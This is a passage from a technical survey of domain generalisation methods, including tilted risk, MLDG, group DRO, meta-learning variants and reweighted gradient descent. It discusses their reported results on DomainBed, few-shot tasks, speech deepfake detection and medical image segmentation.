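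$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{d=1}^m F_d(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{d=1}^m e^{t R_d(\theta - \alpha F_d'(\theta))}\right).$$

In the example with two quadratic losses, again with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, the solutions are as follows.

| Tilt | $\theta$, tilting whole split objectives | $\theta$, tilting held-out losses only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (MLDG) | 0.856 | 0.856 |
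| 10 | 0.855 | 0.740 |
| $\to \infty$ | 0.849 | 0.667 |

Tilting the whole objectives changes little. Each split counts both domains once, one before the inner step and one after it, so the two totals are almost the same (0.472 and 0.459 at $\theta = 0.849$). A domain with a high loss raises both totals, so tilting can't give it much extra weight. With more source domains the totals would still overlap heavily, since every domain contributes to every split.

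The held-out losses keep the domains separate. Tilting only these losses moves the solution back past ERM to 2/3, where tilting without an inner step also ends. Both held-out losses are 0.32 at that point. The inner step then has no effect on the solution for any $\alpha$ up to about 0.15. The exact agreement is specific to two quadratic losses in one parameter, but it shows that a high tilt can cancel the effect of meta-learning instead of adding to it.

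At moderate tilts both parts have some effect. For a small inner step, a Taylor expansion of the second term in the combined objective gives

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_d e^{tR_d(\theta)}\right) - \alpha\sum_d w_d\, F_d'(\theta)\cdot R_d'(\theta),$$

where $w_d$ is the usual tilted weight of domain $d$. The combination thus rewards alignment mostly for the domains with high losses, while MLDG rewards it equally for all of them. This might suit a domain that is hard because the model relies on features that work only elsewhere. If the domain is hard because a fifth of its labels are wrong, the extra weight would be wasted on it.

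Tilting the held-out loss is also difficult in practice because MLDG usually draws one split per iteration and holds out one domain, and a tilt has no effect on a single loss. The learner must either go through all $m$ splits before each update, which multiplies the computation, or keep a running estimate of the tilted held-out loss, as the stochastic solver for ordinary tilting does.

The full method of Bae and colleagues includes a penalty similar to a tilt on the held-out losses. It adds $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of these losses to their sum. With two source domains, this multiplies the gradient of the higher held-out loss by $1 + \lambda/2$ and that of the lower one by $1 - \lambda/2$. A small positive tilt also shifts weight towards the higher loss, but by an amount that grows with the gap between the losses. Bae and colleagues normally use a very small $\lambda$, so both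 weights stay positive. The penalty raised accuracy on the reversed target from 64.2% to 70.4% and reduced the standard deviation across trials from 3.2 points to 0.9. This result is encouraging for the second way of combining the methods, but it comes from one artificial shift and a different formula from tilting.

### The worst task in few-shot learning

Most experiments that combine meta-learning with a worst-case or tilted objective concern few-shot learning, so the model adapts to labelled target examples before the test, which domain generalisation forbids. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, replaced the average in MAML with a maximum:

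$$\min_\theta \; \max_i \; R_i\big(\theta - \alpha R_i'(\theta)\big).$$

The training algorithm, TR-MAML, takes the gradient step and computes the loss on the same task $i$, so it doesn't simulate a shift between domains. It keeps a weight for each task and raises the weights of tasks with high losses. Its guarantee covers any new task that is a mixture of the training tasks, just as the guarantee for worst-domain training covers mixtures of the source domains.

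The first experiment was to learn a sine curve from a few points. Each task consisted of curves whose heights fell within a narrow range, with arbitrary horizontal shifts. Training used 95 easy tasks with low curves and 5 hard ones with the highest curves, and the test used all 490 ranges. Most test tasks therefore had intermediate heights, which were absent from training and which no mixture of low and high curves produces. With five points per curve, TR-MAML reduced the mean squared error on the worst task from MAML's 3.89 to 2.82, while the average error rose from 1.02 to 1.09. With ten points, the worst-task error fell from 2.57 to 1.68. The 95% confidence intervals for MAML and TR-MAML overlap in all of these comparisons.

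The second experiment used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and gave clearer results. Each alphabet was a task. Collins and colleagues trained on 25 alphabets and tested on 20 new ones. The model had to tell apart five or twenty characters from the same alphabet.

| Problem | Average accuracy, MAML | Average accuracy, TR-MAML | Worst alphabet, MAML | Worst alphabet, TR-MAML |
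|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 characters, 1 example each | 93.5 | 93.1 | 82.5 | 85.3 |
| 20 characters, 1 example each | 67.6 | 74.3 | 49.7 | 58.4 |
| 20 characters, 5 examples each | 80.0 | 87.6 | 67.9 | 78.2 |

TR-MAML's large gains with twenty characters may also come from drawing alphabets equally often. MAML drew them in proportion to the number of problems they could supply. An alphabet with 50 characters offers nearly 900 million times as many sets of twenty as one with 25, so MAML would almost never train on the smaller one. On the training alphabets with one example per character, MAML scored 99.2% when Collins and colleagues weighted the alphabets by these proportions and 76.5% when they weighted them equally. Equal sampling alone might have closed much of the gap, as it did in the group DRO experiments on images, but the comparison does not include MAML with equal sampling.

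In 2023, Li, Beirami and colleagues applied a tilt to the same problem by replacing the average of MAML's adapted losses with a tilted average across tasks. This corresponds to tilting only the held-out losses. They followed the sine-curve setup of Collins and colleagues, with 5,000 tasks, and measured squared error after adaptation.

| Error across test tasks | MAML | TR-MAML | Tilted MAML, $t = 2$ |
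|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| Average over the worst tenth | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.29 |
| Highest | 19.1 | 14.31 | 13.59 |
| Standard deviation | 1.63 | 1.51 | 1.33 |

Tilted MAML did best on every measure, including the highest error, which TR-MAML is designed to minimise directly. Li, Beirami and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of solving the min-max problem with so many tasks. That is plausible, because when training minimises the maximum over 5,000 tasks, most of the data soon have little influence. However, the table gives no error margins and includes only one value of the tilt.

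*Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2025) lets the opponent generate new tasks as well as reweight old ones. In the sine problem, each task has two settings, the height and horizontal shift of its curve. A normalising flow, an invertible network that reshapes a simple distribution, learns to produce settings on which the model adapts badly. The method, AR-MAML, penalises $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\phi)$ to limit how far the generated distribution $p_\phi$ moves from the initial distribution $p_0$.

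Tilting penalises the KL divergence with its arguments the other way round, and this leads to different weights. For a fixed set of tasks with initial probabilities $u_i$ and losses $\ell_i$, an opponent who pays $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q)$ would choose

$$q_i = \frac{\lambda u_i}{\eta - \ell_i},$$

where the constant $\eta$ makes the weights sum to one. High losses still count for more, but the weights are not exponential. No task can lose all its weight, because the penalty would then be infinite. A tilt has no such floor, and at a high value the easiest tasks have practically no weight.

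The table shows results for sine curves with five points each, averaged over five runs. The initial task distribution was uniform. The last two columns give the average error on the worst half of the tasks.

| Method | Average, initial tasks | Average, generated tasks | Worst half, initial tasks | Worst half, generated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.499 | 0.508 | 0.858 | 0.883 |
| TR-MAML | 0.539 | 0.548 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
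| DR-MAML | 0.479 | 0.499 | 0.793 | 0.836 |
| DRO-MAML | 0.481 | 0.502 | 0.816 | 0.826 |
| AR-MAML | 0.459 | 0.405 | 0.782 | 0.671 |

DR-MAML minimises the average loss on a fixed share of the worst tasks, and DRO-MAML is a version of group DRO. AR-MAML has the lowest error throughout, but its own adversary generated the generated tasks, so it had trained on them and the other methods had not. The initial tasks provide a fairer comparison, and AR-MAML's lead over DR-MAML on them is small. TR-MAML did worse on average than plain MAML, both here and in predicting the motion of a pendulum, but it did better than MAML on the initial tasks for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum. Together with the tilted MAML results, this favours a moderate emphasis on hard tasks over minimising only the largest task loss.

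AR-MAML also needs a simulator that can create a task from any settings the flow generates. This is possible for sine curves and pendulums, but PACS has no setting that turns a photograph into a sketch.

The sine results in particular don't show how the model would do without target examples. Because the horizontal shift is random, the curves average to zero at every point. The best prediction before adaptation is therefore zero everywhere, provided the weights on the training tasks don't favour some shifts over others. All the differences in the tables come from how well the model adapts, and in domain generalisation it has no target examples to adapt to.

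### Tests without target examples

No published experiment appears to add an exponential tilt to MLDG or a similar method and test the result on an unseen domain with no target examples. In related work, *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* combines meta-learning with a worst case over altered images from a single source, not over reweightings of several known domains. *Meta Curvature-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2024) combines meta-learning with a search for flat minima.

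Ponti, Aralikatte and colleagues (2021) ran the closest test in *Minimax and Neyman-Pearson Meta-Learning for Outlier Languages*, treating languages as domains. They argued that the languages with labelled data are a poor sample of all languages. Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically labelled sentences, covers only 18 of the world's 245 language families, so the assumption that source and target languages come from the same distribution fails badly. They kept isolated languages and small families for the test. For labelling each word's part of speech, this left 99 treebanks (sets of labelled sentences) for training and 16 for testing.

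Their minimax version of MAML puts an adversarial weight on each language. This is TR-MAML's objective, which a tilt would approximate. Their Neyman-Pearson version keeps the average but adds weight to each language whose loss exceeds a threshold, set at 0.1. They trained each version with ordinary gradient steps and also with a modified optimiser in which the updates to the model and to the language weights each account for the other's next update. As in MAML, they used the same language for the inner step and the loss after it.

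They tested the models after 0, 5, 10 and 20 examples from the target language. The table gives the $F_1$ scores with no examples. $F_1$ combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The second task, answering questions about a passage, had far fewer languages, and four at a time served as targets.

| Training | Word labels, average | Word labels, worst language | Questions, average | Questions, worst language |
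|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled languages | 51.01 | 14.34 | 61.66 | 52.43 |
| MAML | 51.50 | 24.11 | 62.51 | 51.10 |
| Minimax | 51.82 | 20.41 | 63.06 | 53.10 |
| Minimax, modified optimiser | 52.46 | 16.42 | 62.10 | 51.93 |
| Threshold | 51.68 | 26.81 | 61.89 | 52.83 |
| Threshold, modified optimiser | 53.05 | 22.55 | 62.75 | 53.96 |

On word labels, all four worst-case variants had slightly better averages than MAML. But both minimax versions scored lower than MAML on the worst language, by 3.7 and 7.7 points, although they are meant to protect such languages. On question answering, minimax training raised the lowest $F_1$ score by two points, but the lowest exact-match score fell from 42.75 to 41.01. Ponti and colleagues describe the results for the worst language as mixed and suggest that the number and variety of training languages may explain the difference between the tasks. The scores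 without target examples have no error margins, and a minimum over a few languages can change a lot between runs.

The failure on word labels fits the theory of mixtures. Minimax training protects against poor performance on the hardest source language, but the hardest target language may be hard for other reasons, such as a script or word order that no source language has. With five labelled examples from the target language, the ordering reversed, and the lowest word-label score was 35.03 for MAML and 37.61 for minimax training.

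## What the benchmarks show

According to *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024), research on domain generalisation had no common standard for training and testing before DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in 2020. DomainBed is a software suite that trains every method on the same data with the same networks and gives each the same number of tuning attempts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reran the experiments for the version of their paper published in 2021, so its scores differ slightly from those in the first version.

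### Datasets and tuning in DomainBed

DomainBed contains seven image datasets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST use handwritten digits with artificial domains, and the six domains of Rotated MNIST are digits rotated by angles from 0° to 75°. The other five datasets contain real images. PACS and VLCS have four domains each. Office-Home shows everyday objects in art, clip art, product pictures and photographs, and Terra Incognita has photographs of wild animals from camera traps at four locations. DomainNet's six domains are clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches. Each domain serves as the target in turn.

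For every method, including ERM, and every target domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and train with each. They repeat the whole study three times with new settings, initial parameters and data splits, training 58,000 models in total. The standard errors over the three repetitions therefore include chance variation from tuning, which earlier papers often ignored.

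On the real images, every method starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trains on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured images, about a tenth of which are converted to greyscale. The greyscale conversion simulates a small shift towards sketches, and ERM benefits from it too.

### Choosing a model without the target

The researcher must then choose among the 20 combinations, and this choice also needs an assumption about the target. DomainBed offers three rules:

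1. *Training-domain validation* sets aside a fifth of each source domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on these images together. It assumes that the target resembles the sources.
2. *Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* trains one model for each source domain, leaving that domain out and testing on it. It picks the settings with the highest average accuracy and trains a final model with them on all the sources. It assumes that the sources and the target come from the same distribution over domains.
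3. *Test-domain validation* picks the model with the highest accuracy on a set-aside part of the target.

Test-domain validation uses labels from the target domain to choose hyperparameters, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid benchmark. They include it to show how much a better choice of hyperparameters could improve results, and they limit its advantage by allowing only one evaluation on the target domain per hyperparameter combination and no early stopping. They consider a method incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its hyperparameters.

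### Scores for ERM, MLDG and group DRO

The table gives accuracy on the target, in per cent, with training-domain validation. The margins are standard errors.

| Dataset | ERM | MLDG | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 52.1 ± 0.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 97.9 ± 0.0 | 98.0 ± 0.0 |
| VLCS | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 77.2 ± 0.4 | 76.7 ± 0.6 |
| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 84.9 ± 1.0 | 84.4 ± 0.8 |
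| Office-Home | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 66.8 ± 0.6 | 66.0 ± 0.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 47.7 ± 0.9 | 43.2 ± 1.1 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 41.2 ± 0.1 | 33.3 ± 0.2 |
| Average | 66.6 | 66.7 | 64.8 |

MLDG and ERM are practically tied, with averages that differ by less than 0.2 points. If the errors on different datasets are independent, the standard error of this difference is about 0.35, so MLDG is unlikely to improve the average by much more than a point. The results on single datasets are less precise. With three repetitions, ERM and MLDG would have to differ by about three points on PACS for the difference to be statistically significant.

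With this selection rule, none of the 13 competitors beat ERM by more than one point on average, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement. They say the one-point limit holds for all three rules, but in their own scores CORAL exceeded it with cross-validation, averaging 65.0% compared with 63.2% for ERM. CORAL matches the means and covariances of features across domains.

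A tie with ERM is also weak evidence against the idea behind a method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most of the methods behave like ERM at some settings. For example, MLDG is close to ERM when $\beta$ is near zero, so if the hyperparameter search finds such a setting, MLDG can match ERM whether or not simulated shifts are useful.

Group DRO, the limit of domain-level tilting, did worse than ERM, mostly because of a 7.6-point deficit on DomainNet. Without that dataset, it was within a point of ERM on average under every selection rule. The deficit may arise because group DRO gives most of the weight to a source domain that stays difficult throughout training and neglects domains from which the network could learn more. *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues, 2023) reprints DomainBed's accuracies on single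 targets, which fit this explanation. With infographics as the target, and therefore absent from training, group DRO scored 17.5% and ERM 18.8%. With paintings as the target and infographics among the sources, the scores were 33.8% and 46.7%. As a proportion of ERM's accuracy, the deficit was also smaller with infographics as the target than with any other domain.

The other selection rules give the following results.

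| Selection rule | Dataset | ERM | MLDG | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | Colored MNIST | 36.7 ± 0.1 | 36.7 ± 0.2 | 36.8 ± 0.1 |
| Cross-validation | Terra Incognita | 41.4 ± 1.4 | 46.2 ± 0.9 | 44.9 ± 1.4 |
| Cross-validation | Average of all seven | 63.2 | 64.0 | 62.7 |
| Test-domain | Colored MNIST | 57.8 ± 0.2 | 58.2 ± 0.4 | 61.1 ± 0.9 |
| Test-domain | Terra Incognita | 53.0 ± 0.3 | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 52.4 ± 0.1 |
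| Test-domain | Average of all seven | 68.7 | 68.7 | 67.9 |

With cross-validation, MLDG leads ERM by 0.8 points on average, almost entirely because of its results on Terra Incognita. ERM is a point ahead on that dataset with test-domain validation, so MLDG's lead is probably due to a poor choice of settings for ERM. Changing the selection rule altered ERM's average by up to 5.5 points, far more than the difference between ERM and MLDG under any one rule.

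### Colored MNIST under the three rules

ERM averages 51.5% on Colored MNIST, but its accuracy depends heavily on the target domain. It scores about 10% when the target is the domain with the reversed colours, so it must average about 72% on the other two. In those runs the reversed domain is one of the sources, so colour agrees with the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled images. ERM therefore learns the shape instead and comes close to the maximum of 75%. Adding one source domain where the colour shortcut fails thus solves the problem without any special training method.

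The cross-validation score of 36.7% is the average of 50%, 50% and 10%, and there is a plausible reason for those three numbers. When the reversed domain is a source, cross-validation trains on one domain and tests on another in which colour has the opposite meaning. A model that has learned the colours does very badly on this test, so cross-validation selects settings with which a model learns almost nothing, and the final model scores 50% by guessing. When the reversed domain is the target, a model that uses colour does well on both held-out tests, but its accuracy on the target falls to about 10%. MLDG uses the same kind of split to train its parameters, and two source domains are too few either for training this way or for selecting settings.

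Selecting by target accuracy helps group DRO more than ERM, and it helps V-REx, which can give negative weights to easy domains, much more than either. V-REx reached 67.0% with this rule but only 51.8% with training-domain validation. The random search had therefore found settings that reduced the reliance on colour, but selecting by accuracy on the source domains did not pick them. If group DRO stayed near 72% on the other two targets, its accuracy on the reversed domain was still below 40%, which is worse than guessing. This fits the theory, because no mixture of the sources reverses the colours.

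### Why earlier gains shrank

Before DomainBed, the best published averages from specialised methods were 84.5% on PACS, 75.9% on VLCS and 65.5% on Office-Home. In the first version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached 85.7%, 77.4% and 67.5% with ERM. They suspected that the larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning explained the improvement, and later measured the effects of the first two.

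| ERM version | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no augmentation | 75.8 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 35.0 | 35.8 |
| ResNet-18, augmentation | 75.8 | 79.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 |
| ResNet-50, no augmentation | 78.6 | 83.2 | 67.7 | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| ResNet-50, augmentation | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 |

With augmentation, the larger network raised the average over these five datasets from 58.0% to 63.3%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report a gain of 3.7 points because their averages include the digit datasets, which use a different network. On PACS the gain was 6.4 points, more than twice MLDG's gain over pooled training with AlexNet. Augmentation helped a lot on Terra Incognita but slightly lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on three datasets.

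A researcher who compared a new method on a ResNet-50 with older ERM scores from a smaller network would therefore credit the method with improvement that came from the larger network. A difference in networks cannot explain MLDG's original gain, because Li and colleagues used the same network for MLDG and the baseline. Chance may have contributed to that gain, and a stronger network may also leave less for MLDG to correct. DomainBed cannot separate these explanations, because it changed the network, the augmentation and the tuning together.

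The ERM baseline has continued to improve. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) made a series of changes to ERM training and found that each improved performance, in some cases by over 2%. A new method now has to outperform this stronger version of ERM.

### Re-weighted gradient descent

The nearest test of tilting on unseen domains is the re-weighted gradient descent (RGD) of Kumar and colleagues. In each batch, RGD multiplies the gradient of example $i$ by

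$$w_i = e^{\gamma\min(\ell_i,\,\tau)}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\tau + 1},$$

where $\tau$ is a limit on the loss used to compute the weight. Up to this limit, RGD is the online form of tilting with $t = \gamma$. An example with a loss above $\tau$ keeps its gradient but gains no further weight.

The tilt is mild. An example with zero loss has weight 1, and no example can have a weight above $e^{\tau/(\tau+1)}$, which is less than $e \approx 2.72$. Kumar and colleagues describe a tuning grid of $\tau = 0, 2, 4, 6$ and $8$, for which the largest weights are 1, 1.95, 2.23, 2.36 and 2.43. Setting $\tau = 0$ gives ordinary training. A higher limit $\tau$ also comes with a smaller tilt, which falls from 1/3 at $\tau = 2$ to 1/9 at $\tau = 8$. By comparison, an unclipped tilt of 2 gives an example with a loss of 1.1 six times the weight of one with a loss of 0.2.

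RGD works at the sample level and ignores domain labels, so the experiments do not test domain-level tilting.

On DomainBed, Kumar and colleagues added RGD to FRR, a regulariser that discourages a network from relying only on the simplest features, and to FRR-L, a version with a fixed final layer. They used training-domain validation.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
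| ERM | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 40.9 | 67.6 |
| FRR-L | 85.7 | 76.6 | 68.4 | 44.2 | 68.73 |
| FRR-L with RGD | 87.6 | 78.6 | 69.8 | 46.0 | 70.48 |
| FRR | 87.5 | 77.6 | 69.4 | 45.1 | 69.90 |
| FRR with RGD | 88.2 | 78.6 | 69.8 | 45.8 | 70.60 |

RGD raised average accuracy by 1.75 points with FRR-L and by 0.70 with FRR. The standard errors are at most 0.3 points. Accuracy rose on 17 of the 18 targets with FRR-L and on 16 with FRR, which would be very unlikely if RGD had no effect.

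It is less clear that tilting alone would beat ERM. The DomainBed tables in the first version of the paper, including the appendix tables, contain no run of RGD on plain ERM, and the ERM scores come from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. The gap between the two bases shrinks from 1.17 points to 0.12 when RGD is added, so RGD and FRR may partly correct the same weakness. RGD also changes the effective step size, because its weights are all at least 1. Kumar and colleagues retuned the learning rate along with $\tau$, so some of the gain may come from extra tuning.

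The exact form of the weights seems to matter little. A variant with weights derived from the reverse KL divergence, which rise more steeply with the loss, averaged 70.25% with FRR-L and 70.35% with FRR. These scores are within 0.3 points of those for exponential weights.

On PACS, RGD lowered accuracy on sketches from 83.5% to 81.1% with FRR-L as the base and from 84.5% to 82.4% with FRR, but raised it on all the other targets. The theory does not guarantee an improvement on sketches, because reweighting photographs, paintings and cartoons cannot produce a sketch. On DomainNet, where the sources include quick drawings and clip art, RGD raised accuracy on sketches by about one percentage point.

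Kumar and colleagues also added RGD to MAML, using it to weight whole few-shot tasks. On miniImageNet with one example per class, this raised accuracy on the worst 10% of tasks from 30.94% to 33.33%. On Omniglot, accuracy on the worst 10% rose from 84.33% to 86.61% with twenty characters, but with five characters the improvement was smaller than the error margins.

### Clipping and ordinary TERM

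In a later version of *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kumar and colleagues compared RGD with TERM on ImageNet, without a change of domain. ERM scored 78.44 ± 0.35%, TERM 78.03 ± 0.27% and RGD 79.11 ± 0.12%. Removing the clipping lowered RGD's score by about one point, so RGD's results on DomainBed may not carry over to an unclipped tilt.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to outliers, which can receive huge weights in TERM. They tested this by giving random wrong labels to part of CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100. The table gives test accuracy.

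| Dataset | Wrong labels | ERM | TERM | RGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 76.83 ± 2.30 | 58.7 ± 39.76 | 90.69 ± 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 70.77 ± 2.31 | 73.17 ± 31.59 | 88.90 ± 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 50.86 ± 0.27 | 63.85 ± 1.40 | 64.61 ± 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 43.01 ± 1.16 | 46.59 ± 22.80 | 57.17 ± 0.80 |

The very large margins for TERM suggest that some of its runs collapsed and others did well. Clipping would plausibly prevent such collapses, which explains why RGD is more reliable than TERM. But it does not explain why RGD beats ERM by 18 points on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels. RGD's weights never fall as the loss rises, so it gives a mislabelled example at least as much weight as an example with a lower loss. ERM weights all examples equally, so wrong labels should harm it less. TERM's average is also higher than ERM's in three of the four rows, although Kumar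 and colleagues say it performs poorly because it emphasises mislabelled examples. Something other than the weighting of wrong labels, perhaps a difference in step size or training time, must contribute to these results.

### Pretraining and what counts as unseen

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that the accuracy of an ImageNet-pretrained network on a new domain depends mainly on its accuracy on ImageNet. The comparison between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 is consistent with this, though two networks are too few for a strong test. If they are right, the choice between ERM, MLDG and group DRO has a small effect because all three start from the same features and train for a relatively short time.

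Pretraining also makes it harder to tell which target domains are new to the model, as with the photographs in PACS. On DomainNet, ERM's accuracy was 59.6% on photographs and 12.2% on quick drawings. The model's familiarity with photographs from ImageNet probably contributes to this difference, but quick drawings also contain less information than photographs, so the scores alone are not enough to determine how much it contributes.

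The problem could be worse for networks pretrained on images from across the web, which include drawings, paintings and clip art. If such a network can already recognise sketched giraffes, testing it on sketches measures whether training on the other domains preserves that ability. A method that changes the network very little could then do well without learning anything from the differences among the source domains. The DomainBed scores come from ResNet-50s, so they do not show how MLDG and worst-domain training compare with ERM for networks pretrained this way.

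### Speech deepfakes

Qin and colleagues recently tested MLDG with a larger pretrained network by training detectors of artificial speech on top of XLS-R, which has 300 million parameters and was pretrained on unlabelled recordings. The training data contained fakes from six speech generation systems. Each system's fakes formed one domain together with all the genuine recordings, and a copy of each domain with added noise brought the total to 12. MLDG split these at random into meta-train and meta-test domains. Training therefore simulated shifts to new generators and noise conditions, but all the original recordings came from one collection.

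The detectors were then tested on four other collections. The table gives the equal error rate (in per cent, lower is better), which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of genuine recordings rejected. AASIST and Conformer-TCM are classifiers that use the XLS-R features. "ERM, noise" pools the same 12 domains that MLDG uses.

| Test collection | AASIST: ERM | AASIST: ERM, noise | AASIST: MLDG | Conformer: ERM | Conformer: ERM, noise | Conformer: MLDG |
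|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2021 DF | 3.69 | 2.61 | 2.69 | 2.06 | 2.11 | 2.19 |
| In-the-Wild | 10.46 | 7.21 | 8.43 | 7.79 | 7.97 | 6.47 |
| Fake-or-Real | 7.47 | 4.90 | 8.48 | 10.69 | 5.31 | 5.91 |
| Codecfake | 24.41 | 24.83 | 23.96 | 25.43 | 22.86 | 21.79 |
| Average | 11.5 | 9.9 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 9.6 | 9.1 |

MLDG had lower error than ERM trained on the original recordings in six of eight cases. But adding the noisy recordings to ERM's training data lowered its average error by 1.6 and 1.9 points with the two classifiers, without any meta-learning. Against this fairer baseline, MLDG's average error was a point higher with AASIST and half a point lower with Conformer-TCM. MLDG beat that baseline with both classifiers only on Codecfake.

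These results all come from a single random seed. Qin and colleagues' tests of their modified method give a rough idea of how much the results can vary. With AASIST on In-the-Wild, the method's error was 6.09% with a displacement of 0.001, 8.63% with 0.005 and 7.06% with 0.01. The change in displacement could explain these differences, but so could variation between runs of one or two percentage points, which is as large as most of the differences between MLDG and ERM.

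### Medical images from one source

In *FGML-DG*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) combined simulated shifts with extra training on difficult domains for medical image segmentation, which means marking the outline of an organ or tumour. For brain tumours, they trained on one of two types of magnetic resonance image (MRI) and tested on the three remaining types in a dataset of 285 patients. For abdominal organs, they trained on MRI and tested on computed tomography (CT), and also did the reverse.

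With one source there are no real domains to split, so Song and colleagues create artificial ones by changing the brightness of the images along smooth curves. The network takes an inner step on one artificial domain, and the next domain provides the meta-test loss. During the inner step, the network mixes the mean and spread of its early features with stored values from the previous domain, which blends the two domains' styles.

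After meta-learning, the network trains further on a sample of images chosen according to its validation results. If $m_i$ is the score on domain $i$, with 1 the best possible, that domain's sampling proportion is

$$1 - e^{\lg m_i}.$$

If $\lg$ is the base-10 logarithm, a domain that scores 0.9 has a proportion of 0.04 and one that scores 0.6 has 0.20, more than four times as much. This shifts training towards weak domains, as a positive domain-level tilt does, but the weights depend on validation scores and stay fixed during each round of extra training.

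Song and colleagues report that, averaged over five random seeds, the method outperformed other domain generalisation methods on both tasks. This is encouraging for the combination of meta-learning and reweighting, but the method also adds style alignment and a consistency loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either meta-learning or reweighting. The artificial domains also differ only in brightness, which reasonably models a change between scan types but leaves out differences in resolution or patients.

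### A handful of targets

The error margins in these benchmarks mostly describe how much results would vary if researchers repeated the training and tested on the same targets, rather than how a method would do on new ones. On PACS, RGD changed the accuracy of FRR by 2.0 points on paintings, 1.8 on cartoons, 1.3 on photographs and −2.1 on sketches. The average gain is 0.75 points, with a standard error of almost one point if the four styles are treated as random draws from a larger set. PACS alone therefore cannot show whether RGD would help on a fifth style, even if repeated runs gave identical results. The pattern across 18 targets is better evidence, but targets in the same dataset are not independent because they share most of their sources.

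Rare failures are even harder to detect. Four randomly drawn targets have a 66% chance of missing a failure that affects a tenth of all domains, the same chance as for four source domains. Researchers also choose their targets for convenience, so the benchmark domains are not a random sample of the places where someone might use a model.

Average accuracy is a poor measure for methods that aim to improve the worst case. The table shows accuracy on the target domain that was hardest for ERM in each of four DomainBed datasets.

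| Hardest target | ERM | MLDG | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, sketches | 79.3 ± 1.0 | 76.6 ± 1.1 | 78.3 ± 2.0 |
| VLCS, LabelMe photographs | 64.3 ± 0.9 | 65.2 ± 0.7 | 63.4 ± 0.9 |
| Office-Home, clip art | 52.4 ± 0.3 | 53.2 ± 0.6 | 52.7 ± 0.7 |
| DomainNet, quick drawings | 12.2 ± 0.4 | 13.4 ± 0.3 | 9.3 ± 0.3 |

Group DRO beat ERM only on clip art, by less than the error margin. MLDG slightly outperformed ERM on three of the four targets, though only the difference on quick drawings is clearly larger than the noise. So group DRO's lower average was not offset by better results on difficult targets.

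Each target domain has its own sources and its own trained model, so the lowest score in a dataset comes from the hardest of several training problems. It therefore differs from the worst-domain loss that group DRO minimises for a single model. To measure a single model's worst case, researchers would have to train it once, test it on many unseen domains and report losses as well as accuracy. Losses matter because a method can make a model's errors much less confident without changing its accuracy, as tilting does in the calculation for coloured digits.
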